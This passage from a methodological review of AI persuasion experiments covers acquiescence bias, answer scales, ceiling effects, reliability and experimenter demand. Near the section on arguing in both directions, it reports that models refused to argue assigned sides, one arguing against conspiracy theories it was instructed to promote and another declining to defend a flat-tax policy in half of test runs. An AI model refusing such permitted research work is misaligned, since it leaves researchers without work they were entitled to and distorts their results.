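Choosing the estimate by a test also makes the confidence interval misleading. A 95% interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time. In calculations based on the welfare experiment, the interval from this procedure contained it 92.4% of the time when there was no gap. That fell to 43% when the gap was 0.19 points on the three-point scale, about two thirds of the treatment effect, because the test usually failed to detect the gap and the researcher then reported a narrow interval around the wrong value.

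Liu and Zhang recommend instead that researchers explain why they expect the gap to be small, and report how large it would have to be to overturn their conclusion. For a pooled estimate that is t times its standard error, the smallest gap that would make it insignificant at the 5% level, as a multiple of the estimate, is

2(1 − 1.96/t).

At t = 10, the gap would have to be 1.6 times the estimated effect, which is hard to imagine. But a gap of 35% of the estimate, the average in the published studies Liu and Zhang reviewed, would make the size of the effect wrong by about 18%.

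A large study can avoid the problem by analyzing only first conversations. The three 2026 attitude studies had 4,055 participants. If their first conversations were divided among conditions in the same proportions as all conversations in the first two studies, about 1,900 would have been with an unrestricted AI persuader and 460 in the control group. With an SD of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 between baseline and final answers, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect would extend about 1.5 points in each direction. That is precise enough to measure an effect of 13.9 points, although these participants would still have answered the baseline question.

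## Agreement statements and the tendency to agree

The wording of the opinion question can distort an estimate of persuasion, whether people answer it once or twice. Many surveys present a statement and ask how strongly people agree with it. Some people tend to agree whatever the statement says, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. If a conversation with an AI system strengthens this tendency, and the system always argues for the statement, the system will look more persuasive than it is.

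### How people answer an agreement item

*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) describes four steps in answering an item such as "I am usually happy". A person reads the statement, works out that the researchers want to know how often she is happy, judges how often she is, and converts that judgment into a degree of agreement. A direct question, such as "How often are you happy?" with answers from "never" to "always", removes the last step.

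Even careful people can choose an answer that misrepresents their view. Someone who is always happy may disagree with "I am usually happy" because "usually" is too weak. A man who wants to stop all immigration might disagree that the UK should admit slightly fewer immigrants, and his answer would look like support for immigration. People also use "strongly" differently, some for an extreme position and others for a position they are sure of.

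Acquiescence is a separate problem, documented in more than a hundred studies. Saris and colleagues list three explanations, each with some support. Some people agree to be polite and avoid friction. Some assume the researchers believe the statement and defer to them. Others take shortcuts. People who check a claim tend to look first for reasons it is true, so those who stop early tend to agree.

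Earlier comparisons of agreement items with direct questions gave mixed results. Saris and colleagues tested both in the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of people in many countries. In one experiment, some people rated their agreement that doctors "usually" discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, and others rated the same statement with "rarely". A direct version asked how often doctors do this. Across the experiments, answers to the agreement items were of much lower quality. This measure combines the reliability of answers with how little they depend on the question format. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, has also adopted direct questions.

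### How large acquiescence can be

Comparing answers to opposite statements shows how much acquiescence matters. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, asked 53 questions about rumors, conspiracy theories and political facts in six surveys in the United States and China. Each participant saw either the original statement (for example, that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump) or its negation. Without acquiescence, the share who accept the original should equal the share who reject the negation. For 52 of the 53 questions, a larger share accepted the original than rejected the negation. In the most striking American example, 64% accepted that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server in October 2016, but only 22% rejected the negated version.

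Hill and Roberts model the two answers as

answer to the original = belief + δ
answer to the negation = belief − δ,

where δ is acquiescence and a high answer always means belief in the original claim. The average of the two answers is then the corrected belief, and half the gap between them is δ. For the FBI question, that gives a belief of 43% and an acquiescence of 21 points. The correction assumes that acquiescence is equally strong for both versions, which Hill and Roberts did not test.

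The measured tendency to agree depends heavily on the sample. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports a replication from August 2025. On Lucid, the volunteer panel that Hill and Roberts used for their US questions on rumors, the original statements received 11.7 points more endorsement than the negated ones. On a panel with better response quality, the gap was only 4.9 points. People with postgraduate degrees also appeared to acquiesce most in the Lucid data, but inattentive and fraudulent participants produced this pattern, and attention checks did not fully remove it.

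Acquiescence can also distort research on who is easiest to persuade. If researchers measure both a personal trait and a political opinion with agreement items, people who agree with everything score high on both. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) shows across 160 tests that acquiescence can severely distort relationships between attitudes and reverse their sign.

None of this evidence comes from AI conversations, and much of it concerns factual claims that participants knew little about. Acquiescence may be weaker when people are asked about policies they already have a view on.

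### When acquiescence cancels and when it does not

Like other reporting errors, acquiescence cancels out if it adds the same amount to both groups' answers. But if it adds 5 points in the control group and 8 in the treatment group, a true 10-point increase in agreement appears as a 13-point increase. If the AI had argued against the statement, a true 10-point decrease would have appeared as a 7-point decrease.

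A conversation could raise or lower acquiescence. A friendly chat may make people more agreeable, and ten minutes of reading arguments may tire them, so they answer the last questions less carefully. But they know more about the issue afterwards, and may have less need to agree by default.

Acquiescence can also shrink the measured effect. Suppose some people rate every statement at 80, whatever they think. Their answers cannot show persuasion. If they make up a share q_T of the treated group and q_C of the control group, the true effect on opinion is τ and the average opinion without persuasion is 50, the measured effect when the AI argues for the statement is

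(1 − q_T)τ + (q_T − q_C)(80 − 50).

The table gives the measured effect in points when the true effect is 10 and 10% of the control group always answers 80.

| Treated participants who always answer 80 | AI argues for the statement | AI argues against it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 11 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 20% | 11 | 5 | 8 |

Averaging over both directions of argument removes the error caused by a change in acquiescence, but it does not correct the shrinking of the measured effect. The replication of Hill and Roberts gives a rough idea of how large that shrinking is. If the gaps it found came from people who would accept either version of a statement, those people gave about 5% of the answers on the better panel and 12% on Lucid. If these figures carried over to AI studies, an effect measured with agreement items would shrink by the same percentages.

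### AI studies that argue in both directions

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, randomized whether a model argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Participants named a theory they were unsure about, rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true, talked with the model, and then rated it again. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

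If persuasion is equally strong in both directions and the conversation also pushes every answer up by the same amount Δ, then

τ + Δ = 13.6 and −τ + Δ = −12.1,

which gives a τ of about 12.9 points and a Δ of about 0.8. The published confidence interval for the difference between the two effects implies that Δ lies between −0.5 and 2.0. In the second study, with ordinary GPT-4o, the changes were +11.9 and −12.9, so Δ was −0.5. A general tendency to say "true" after a chat therefore explains little of these effects.

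The fourth study used newer models. The same calculation gives a Δ of +3.1 for Claude Opus 4.6, −4.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and +1.2 for Grok 4. Acquiescence should push answers up after every chat, so the mixed signs seem more likely to reflect differences in how well each model argues each side.

But the calculation can't separate acquiescence from a real difference in persuasiveness. If arguments against conspiracy theories are 6 points more persuasive than arguments for them, acquiescence that raised agreement by 3 points would make the two effects look equal. Frantzi and her co-authors found such a difference in their experiment on feminism, where one side moved opinion more than twice as far as the other on a direct scale with no statement to agree with. Randomizing the direction of persuasion also can't rule out that people agree with the chatbot to be polite, since that would exaggerate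 the effect in both directions.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked participants directly about their candidate preference before the 2024 US election, using a scale from strong support for Kamala Harris (0) to strong support for Donald Trump (100). Participants then talked with a model that was randomly assigned to argue for one of the two. A habit of choosing high numbers would shift scores toward Trump in both groups, so it would cancel out when the groups are compared.

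The participants also said how they would vote. The share who chose Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after a pro-Harris chat than after a pro-Trump chat. In a similar experiment in Canada, the share who chose Mark Carney's party was 8.4 points higher after a chat that favored him than after an opposing chat. Acquiescence is unlikely to explain either result. Both figures are differences in the share of people, not points on a scale, and each combines the effects of two opposing conversations.

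Lin and colleagues asked participants about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, using a scale from "Strongly No" to "Strongly Yes". A tendency to say yes could affect answers on this scale. Participants without extreme views talked with a model that argued for or against the measure. Strong opponents and supporters talked with either a model that argued against their view or a control chatbot.

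### AI studies that argue only for the statement

In the 2025 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the model always argued for the policy statement that participants rated. The team balanced the statements politically. For about half of the issues, for example, GPT-4o wrote two liberal and two conservative statements on each topic. This balance keeps a general drift to the left or right from looking like persuasion. A general drift toward agreement could still look like persuasion, because it would raise support for both liberal and conservative statements.

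The mix of items gives better protection against acquiescence. If a conversation makes people agree 3 points more with any statement, the item about good consequences rises by 3 points. The item that calls the policy a bad idea also rises by 3, which becomes a fall of 3 after reverse-scoring, so the two errors cancel. The third item asks directly whether people oppose or support the policy. Even if that answer also rose by 3 points, the average of the three items would be only 1 point too high. Acquiescence could explain the whole average effect of 9.4 points only if the conversation raised agreement with every statement by about 28 points.

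*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* gives the average for each of these items before and after a persuasive chat, pooled across all 1,500 participants.

| Item | Before | After | Change toward the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose or support the policy | 47.2 | 58.5 | 11.4 |
| The policy would be a bad idea | 47.5 | 35.9 | 11.6 |
| The policy would have good consequences | 50.5 | 59.5 | 9.0 |

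If the chat had made people more acquiescent, the last item would have moved furthest toward the policy, but it moved least. Under Hill and Roberts's model, acquiescence changed by (9.0 − 11.6)/2 = −1.3 points. This is the most direct evidence here on the agreement items used in AI persuasion studies, and it gives no sign that the chat increased acquiescence.

The figure is still only a rough check. The two statements are not exact opposites, and the chatbot may have been better at answering objections than at convincing people of benefits. The study also had no group without a persuasive chat, so part of the change could come from answering the same items twice.

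### One question in three formats

Researchers can rewrite their items to avoid or measure acquiescence. Here is a question about immigration in three formats, scored so that a high number means support for lower immigration.

| Format | Question | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The UK should admit fewer immigrants. | 0 = strongly disagree, 100 = strongly agree |
| Reversed agreement | The UK should admit more immigrants. | Same scale, with the answer subtracted from 100 |
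| Direct | Should the UK admit more immigrants than now, fewer, or about the same number? | 0 = many more, 50 = the same, 100 = many fewer |

The reversed version shows why good opposites are hard to write. A woman who is happy with the current number might rate both statements at 20, and her second answer becomes 80 after reversal. The average of 50 describes her well, but the gap between 20 and 80 looks like a strong tendency to disagree. Adding "not" to the original statement makes a more exact opposite, but hurried readers can miss the word. Hill and Roberts found more apparent belief with the negated version in only one pair, about government planning of the 9/11 attacks, and they suspect that they worded that negation poorly.

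Randomly assigning each participant to one of the two agreement versions barely reduces precision. If answers have an SD of 25 points and acquiescence adds or subtracts 5, the SD rises only to √(25² + 5²) = 25.5. Researchers can then estimate the treatment effect separately for each version. The average of the two estimates is the persuasion effect, and half their difference is the change in acquiescence. With equal groups, the average and the half-difference have the same standard error, so a study that can measure persuasion to within 2 points can measure a change in acquiescence equally precisely. Each participant should see the same version before and after the conversation.

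Direct questions avoid the problem of opposites, but researchers have to write suitable answer options for each issue. Agreement items are popular partly because one scale fits every statement, which helps in a study with 707 issues. Asking whether people oppose or support a policy is a good compromise, since this scale also fits any policy.

The American National Election Studies use another format for beliefs about disputed facts. People first choose which of two opposing statements is more likely to be true, and then say how confident they are. Hill and Roberts expect this to reduce acquiescence more than the usual formats, though some acquiescence may remain in the confidence question. The format also takes two questions instead of one.

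Randomizing the direction of argument makes the estimate more precise. Half the difference between two groups that heard opposing arguments estimates the average effect of the two sides, and its standard error is half that of a comparison between a persuaded group and a control group of the same size. Researchers also need a control group to estimate each side's effect separately.

A bigger practical problem is that models may refuse to argue one side. Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, but it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against them. Belief fell by 14.0 points in the group that was supposed to hear arguments in favor. Models also refuse to argue for ordinary policies such as a flat tax, which GPT-5.6-terra declined to defend in 5 of 10 test runs for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* before the researchers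 softened the statement. Researchers who have a model argue for false claims also have an ethical duty to correct them afterwards, as Costello and colleagues did in a second conversation.

### Comparisons between models

When researchers compare models or prompts, a constant bias from acquiescence does not change the difference between two effects, but it does change their ratio. Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 10.6 points when they told models to use facts and evidence and 8.3 points when they simply told them to be persuasive, an advantage of 27%. If acquiescence had added 2 points to both, the true effects would be 8.6 and 6.3 points. The difference would still be 2.3 points, but the advantage would be 36%.

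The bias may also differ between models. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. That many claims might tire participants and make them more acquiescent, or inform them and make them less so. On a single agreement item, a 3.5-point difference in acquiescence could explain that model's whole advantage over the August 2024 version. On the three items that Hackenburg and colleagues averaged, the difference would have to be at least 10.5 points.

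## Scale range, ceilings and the units of an effect

Like the wording of the question, the answer scale affects both the size of an estimate and what it means.

### Sliders, round numbers and coarse scales

On a slider, participants drag a handle along a line, usually from 0 to 100. The handle often starts in the middle, where it can act as an anchor. If it pulled every answer 10% closer to 50, a 10-point difference between the treated and control groups would shrink to 9 points. Participants who skip the question by leaving the handle in place also shrink the measured effect. If 5% of each group did this, a 10-point effect would appear as 9.5 points.

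Some surveys make skipping items harder. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered 30 items about how easily they are persuaded, which measured a personal trait rather than the effect of the conversations. Each item used a slider from 1 to 7 that started at 4. Participants had to move every slider before continuing, so anyone who wanted to answer 4 had to move the handle away and back. Researchers can also hide the handle until participants click on the line, which removes the starting position.

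Many people choose round numbers even when a slider allows every value. This changes individual answers but usually not the average effect. Suppose everyone rounds to the nearest 10 and a conversation raises every opinion by 3 points. If opinions are spread fairly evenly between the rounding boundaries, about seven in ten people give the same answer as before and three in ten move up by 10, so the average change is still 3. The answer 50 may be an exception, because some people choose it when they don't know or don't care, and a small change in opinion may not move them off it.

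When a scale has few positions, respondents have to round their answers. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate GPT-4o on one of two statements: that some government surveillance is necessary, or that social media makes people stupid. Participants rated the statement on a slider with only six positions: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The researchers left out a neutral position so that everyone had to take a side, which the model then argued against.

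On average, participants moved 10.4 points toward the model's position, about half a step on this slider. Every group had a persuasive conversation, so this change is uncontrolled and probably includes some regression to the mean. The slider also has no midpoint, which makes answers less stable. Someone without a clear view has to pick 40 or 60, and picking the other one next time looks like a 20-point change in attitude.

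A coarse scale also reduces precision. Rounding to steps of h points adds an error with an SD of about h/√12, or 5.8 points for steps of 20. If answers otherwise have an SD of 25, this raises the standard error of a post-only estimate by less than 3%. The increase is larger when the estimate is regression-adjusted for the pre-treatment answer, because both answers contain rounding error. If the two errors are unrelated and the answers would otherwise correlate at 0.8, the standard error rises by about 11%, and offsetting this would take 24% more participants.

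Researchers can compare scales by rescaling them all to 0–100. A scale with k positions has k − 1 steps, so each step equals 100/(k − 1) points.

| Positions | Example | One step on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Jiang and colleagues | 25 |
| 6 | Liu and colleagues | 20 |
| 7 | Austin and colleagues | 16.7 |
| 8 | *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* | 14.3 |
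| 9 | Teng and colleagues | 12.5 |
| 11 | Frantzi and colleagues | 10 |

This conversion makes the numbers look comparable even when the answers mean different things. The 8-point scale runs from substantially decreasing defense spending to substantially increasing it, so a step from 4 to 5 turns a supporter of cuts into a supporter of increases, while a step from 7 to 8 only strengthens an existing view. The larger effect that Frantzi and colleagues found, 0.96 points on a scale from 0 to 10, becomes 9.6 points after conversion. That is almost the same as the 9.4-point average in the 2025 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the two are equivalent only if the ends of both scales represent equally extreme views.

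### Averaging several items

Researchers can reduce random error by asking about the same opinion in several ways and averaging the answers. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people and not from random error. If any two items correlate at ρ, the average of k items has a reliability of

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* gives a reliability of 0.90 before the conversation and 0.92 after it for the three items that Hackenburg and colleagues also used. Before the conversation, the items had SDs of 27.4, 29.8 and 27.3 points, and their average had an SD of 25.7. These figures imply that the items correlated at about 0.75, which gives the following reliabilities:

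| Number of items | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Averaging three items instead of using one removes more than half of the error variance, but adding further items helps little. Averaging reduces only errors that differ between items. If a participant misreads the policy, all three answers are wrong in the same direction, and the formula counts that shared error as a real difference between people.

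### Why random error shrinks effects stated in SDs

Random error does not bias an effect stated in scale points. Errors that are too high as often as too low average out to zero in both groups, so the expected difference between the groups stays the same.

An effect stated in SDs does shrink. Researchers calculate it by dividing the effect in points by the SD of the answers, and random error makes that SD larger. The result is

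effect in SDs = (effect in SDs without random error) × √R.

Without random error, the SD in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* would have been about 24.3 points, and a 10-point effect would have been 0.41 SD. The same effect is 0.39 SD with the average of three items and 0.35 SD with a typical single item. Two studies can therefore find the same effect in points but report different effects in SDs because one asked more questions.

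With yes-or-no questions, random error shrinks even the raw effect. Suppose 10% of people, chosen at random, give the opposite of their real answer. If true support is 40%, measured support is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42%. If true support rises to 60%, measured support rises only to 58%, so a 20-point increase is measured as 16 points. Something similar happens at the ends of a slider, where someone whose true answer is 100 can only err downward.

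The choice of SD can matter more than reliability. Liu and colleagues report their 10.4-point change as 0.59 SD. Dividing it by the SD of the first answers (13.8) would give 0.75, and dividing it by the SD of the second answers (22.2) would give 0.47. The SD of the first answers is small because the team reversed the scores of everyone who had agreed with the statement, so that higher scores always meant agreement with the model. All first answers then lay between 0 and 40. Without the reversal, and with equal numbers of supporters and opponents, the SD of the first answers would have been about 28 points and the change 0.37 SD.

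### Ceilings and floors

A ceiling effect occurs when people cannot report the full change in their opinion because they started near the top of the scale. Suppose a model would raise every opinion on two issues by 15 points if a 0–100 scale left room. On an unfamiliar issue, where everyone starts at 50, the measured average effect is 15 points. On a popular issue, where half start at 50 and half at 90, it is 12.5 points, because those who start at 90 can rise by only 10.

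| Issue | Starting answer | True change | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Popular, first half | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Popular, second half | 90 | 15 | 10 |

The measured effect is 15 points on the unfamiliar issue and 12.5 on the popular one, although the model was equally persuasive on both. Ceilings can even reverse the ranking of two models. A more persuasive model that raises every opinion by 18 points would have a measured effect of only 14 points on the popular issue, less than the weaker model's effect on the unfamiliar one. A control group does not fix this, because the points lost to the ceiling never appear in the treated group's answers. The same problem occurs at the floor of the scale when a model argues against a policy and some people start near 0.

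Whether the missing points matter depends on what researchers want to know. If someone at 100 hears more good arguments, her mind may become harder to change, and the slider cannot record that. But she already supported the policy, so the omission would barely affect a referendum forecast.

Lin and colleagues found a clear ceiling when they asked Americans how likely they were to vote. At least half of participants had already put their chance of voting at 100% before the chat. The model encouraged people who favored its candidate to vote and discouraged the others. The table shows how many points higher the answers were after a chat with the model for the participant's own candidate than after a chat with the opposing model.

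| | Started below 100 | Started at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Harris supporters | 5.2 | 0.5 |

People who started at 100 could not score any higher, so the small differences in the last column must come from their scores falling less after a chat with the friendly model.

Uncontrolled change is especially misleading at a ceiling. In the Canadian experiment, supporters of Mark Carney who started at 100 fell by 1.2 points after talking with the pro-Carney model, while those who started lower rose by 5.4 points. At 100, any careless answer lowers the average, and regression to the mean lowers that group's scores while raising the other's. The drop is therefore not evidence that the model discouraged Carney's most committed voters.

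### Leaving room for opinions to move

Researchers can avoid ceilings by choosing topics on which people have moderate views. Costello and colleagues had participants discuss a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, which left room for belief to rise or fall. But the results may not apply to committed believers.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* took 60 policy statements from the pool of 688 used by Hackenburg and colleagues. It favored statements that had produced large effects in the earlier research, with a small penalty for those that most people already strongly supported or opposed. The chosen statements had produced effects of 10.1 to 21.3 points, so the new study's results describe unusually persuadable issues. Average support before the conversation was 50.1, so most participants had room to move.

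Having the model argue against each person's first answer, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, also leaves plenty of room for attitudes to move. Every participant in that study started at least 60 points from the end of the scale that the model was arguing for. However, this design can't show whether a model strengthens views that people already hold.

Another solution is to report the effect separately for people who first disagreed. Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 15.2 points in this group, compared with 9.4 overall. Ceilings probably explain part of the gap, but how much depends on how the effect varies between people. Suppose first answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the conversation raised every opinion by 15.2 points, only people who started above 84.8 would be limited by the top of the scale, and the overall effect would be 14.0 points. Ceilings would then explain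 about a fifth of the gap, and people who already agreed would have to be harder to persuade for other reasons.

But the same averages could come from a few large changes. If one person in four moved by 62 points and the others did not move, the measured effect would be about 15 points among those who first disagreed and 10.7 overall. Ceilings would then explain most of the gap. Researchers can distinguish these cases by looking at the whole distribution of changes among people who started low, not just the average.

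### One scale from Harris to Trump

Lin and colleagues used a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the US think tank AEI, reports that Trump supporters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after talking with the pro-Harris model. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Harris supporters moved more than 2 points toward Trump after talking with the pro-Trump model.

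The published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* contains several objections to this scale. Two of the referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu of the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that the scale forces people to compare the candidates and hides what they think of each one. An answer of 50 could mean that a voter likes both, dislikes both or has no interest in either.

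Suppose people rate each candidate from 0 to 100 in their heads, and their survey answer is 50 plus half the difference between Trump's rating and Harris's. A voter who rates Trump at 90 and Harris at 30 would answer 80, as would a voter who rates Trump at 60 and Harris at 0. A 4-point move toward Harris could mean that a voter likes Harris 8 points more or Trump 8 points less. Asking voters to rate each candidate separately would distinguish these two changes.

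Nai and Vargiu also asked whether forcing a comparison might exaggerate the effect. The researchers replied that a direct contrast gave the cleanest measure, because the models were arguing for one candidate over the other. They added that answers to their voting question, which also let people choose a third candidate or say they would not vote, had shifted by a similar amount, and they took this as evidence that the scale had not inflated the effect.

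That reply is only partly convincing. The vote question shows that the conversations changed more than slider positions. But a 4-point move on a slider and a 2-point change in a candidate's share of voters are different quantities, so the similarity of the numbers does not show that either one is the right size.

Another referee argued that a supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has changed very little, and asked for an analysis of people who had crossed 50. The researchers agreed that changes in the middle matter more for votes, but again pointed to the vote question instead of counting people who crossed 50. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after conversations with the pro-Harris model, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after conversations with the pro-Trump model. In Canada and Poland, the increases were around 10 points among people who had not initially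 supported the model's candidate.

These results answer the objection fairly well, because concessions like the one from 100 to 98 could not have produced them. But they do not show how many people switched from one candidate to the other. In the US, the increase in a candidate's vote share was not detectably different among that candidate's supporters and opponents. Supporters can add to the share only if they had planned to stay home or choose another option, so some of the gain probably came from turnout. A net increase of 2 points could mean that 2% moved toward a candidate and nobody moved away, or that 5% moved toward the candidate and 3% moved away.

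The referees were also concerned about ceilings. Nai and Vargiu suggested leaving out people who already fully supported the model's candidate. The researchers agreed that ceilings had probably lowered their estimates, since a majority of initial supporters were at or very near the end of the scale. But they preferred to report supporters and opponents separately, because all the opponents had plenty of room to move. In response to another referee, they added that discussing the issue each person cared about most might have polarized people and made the ceiling problem worse.

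### Converting points into shares of people

The share of people that a 10-point effect moves across the midpoint depends on how many started just below it. If opinions follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and a conversation raises all of them by τ points, the share above 50 grows by

Φ((μ + τ − 50)/s) − Φ((μ − 50)/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z SDs above its mean. The table shows what happens when every opinion rises by 10 points.

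| Opinions before the conversation | People who cross 50 |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 10% |
| Bell curve, mean 50, SD 25 | 16% |
| Bell curve, mean 50, SD 15 | 25% |
| Bell curve, mean 20, SD 15 | 7% |
| Half at 10, half at 90 | 0% |

The same effect can thus move a quarter of the population across the midpoint or nobody at all.

The same change in points can also equal a different number of SDs in different studies. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, belief fell by 9.1 points (0.46 SD) when participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. With the SD of 25.7 points in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the same fall would be 0.35 SD.

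*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports that a single openly persuasive conversation in its eight-week field experiment shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD, equivalent to 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question. If answers on a 0–100 scale have an SD of 25, 0.36 SD is 9 points, so an effect that sounds modest on a slider can be large as a share of people.

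But this conversion does not apply to other studies. By the bell-curve formula, a uniform shift of 0.36 SD moves at most 14% of people across the boundary, not 21%. The difference may arise because opinions were clustered near the boundary, or because answers to the yes-or-no question shifted more than scores on the attitude measure. So Hackenburg and colleagues' average effect, which was close to 9 points, does not imply that a fifth of their participants changed sides.

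Researchers who want to know how many people changed sides should ask a yes-or-no question as well as using a slider. The slider is still useful because it is more precise. If opinions are normally distributed around 50 with an SD of 25, a post-only experiment would need about 60% more participants to detect a 10-point shift with a yes-or-no question than with a slider.

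## Experimenter demand and how to bound it

Participants may misreport their attitudes even when the items are well worded and the scale is suitable. An experimenter demand effect occurs when participants change their answers because of what they guess the researchers expect or want. Martin Orne described this problem in laboratory experiments in 1962, arguing that people try to be good subjects and help the study succeed. In an AI persuasion study, these participants would overstate their agreement with the chatbot's position, making the estimated effect too large. Participants who want to show that a machine can't persuade them would understate their agreement, making the estimate too small.

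### From a guess to a changed answer

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, explain that a demand effect occurs only if participants guess what result the researchers hope for, want to help them get it, and know which answer would do so. Many people may not care about helping, and some do the opposite of what they think researchers want. Finding the helpful answer can also be hard, because each person usually sees only one version of the text. Someone who reads that a country developing nuclear weapons is a democracy may not realize that other participants read about a dictatorship, and then she can't tell whether the researchers want her to support or oppose an attack.

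The economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, express a similar idea in a model. In simplified form,

reported answer = true answer + φb.

Here b is the participant's belief about which answer the researchers want. It runs from −1 (certain they want a low answer) to 1 (certain they want a high one), and is 0 if she thinks both are equally likely. The other term, φ, is how many points she would move her answer toward the answer they want if she were certain of it. It is zero for people who don't care what the researchers want and negative for people who defy them. If φ is 5 and b is 0.6, she overstates her agreement by 3 points.

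In a comparison of two groups,

reported effect = true effect + (average φb in the treated group − average φb in the control group).

Random assignment does not make the two demand terms equal, because participants can infer from the treatment what the researchers want. In an example from de Quidt and colleagues, people decide how much of $10 to give to a stranger in two versions of a game. They would give $4 in either version if they ignored what they thought the researchers wanted. However, they give $5 in one version because they think the researchers want generosity, and nothing in the other because they think the researchers want selfishness. The estimated effect is therefore $5, although the true effect is zero.

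### What each control group cancels

How much of the demand effect cancels out when the treated and control groups are compared depends on what the control group does. Suppose the true effect is 8 points and treated participants overstate their agreement by 3 more, 1 from goodwill after a pleasant chat and 2 from knowing which way the chatbot argued. Assume also that a neutral chat about the issue does not change opinions.

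| Control group | Demand in the control group | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 0 | 11 |
| Chat about another topic | 1 | 10 |
| Neutral chat about the same issue | 1 | 10 |

A neutral chat about the issue is no better at removing demand than a chat about dogs, because neither indicates which answer participants should give. But the neutral chat also removes the effect of talking about the issue.

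In most of the large AI studies, including *DeliberationBench* and both the 2025 and the 2026 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the comparison group chats about another topic. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes the same design in a 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs, where every participant had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. The model argued against the participant's conspiracy theory in one group and discussed something unrelated in the other.

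Frantzi and colleagues used two comparison groups, one that had no chat and one that discussed feminism with a model that had no assigned stance. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), control participants turned over cards with information about the topic that other participants discussed with a model. That comparison shows what a conversation adds to reading. Both groups also have reason to suspect that the researchers are looking for a change of opinion on the topic.

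None of these control groups removes the 2 points that come from knowing which side the chatbot argued. Comparing chats that argue opposite sides cancels the effect of goodwill but not these 2 points, so half the difference between the groups is again 10 points.

Demand effects cancel best when both groups hear someone argue for the same position. In the first of the 2026 studies, ordinary people recruited online raised agreement by 4.7 pp relative to the control group, and AI systems raised it by 8.2 pp more, for a total of roughly 12.9 pp. Participants could tell which side their partner was on, whether the partner was a person or an AI. If demand was equally strong in both groups, and the human persuaders did not move people's real opinions away from the position they argued for, demand accounts for at most 4.7 pp of the AI's effect.

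This limit is useful, but it assumes that demand is equal in the groups being compared. A participant might give extra credit to a partner who answers instantly and at length. A comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues partly addresses this. An AI system restricted to the speed and message length of human debaters was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unrestricted one. Participants in both groups had the same task and could see the same purpose, so a general wish to help the researchers cannot easily explain the gap.

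### Telling participants the hypothesis

If demand matters, telling people what the researchers expect should change the results. Mummolo and Peterson tested this in five online surveys, none involving AI, with more than 12,000 participants. They repeated five known experiments, including one in which people read about a white supremacist group's request to hold a rally. The treatment version stressed the group's right to free speech, which was expected to make readers more willing to allow the rally.

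Before each experiment, some participants read nothing about its purpose, while others read a hint or the full hypothesis. In one survey, the researchers told some people to expect an effect in one direction and others to expect the opposite. In three surveys, they also offered some participants a bonus of $0.25 if their answers supported the hypothesis. The quantity of interest was how much this information changed the treatment effect:

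(treated − control, with information) − (treated − control, without information).

Stating the hypothesis did not make the effects larger. The only borderline result was a smaller effect among people who knew the hypothesis, and it did not appear again in the next survey. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs, the bonus increased the effect by 14 points in the nuclear weapons experiment and by about 5 in an experiment on welfare. It had no detectable effect in the samples from the survey company Qualtrics. Some people can therefore produce the result researchers want, at least when they are paid to.

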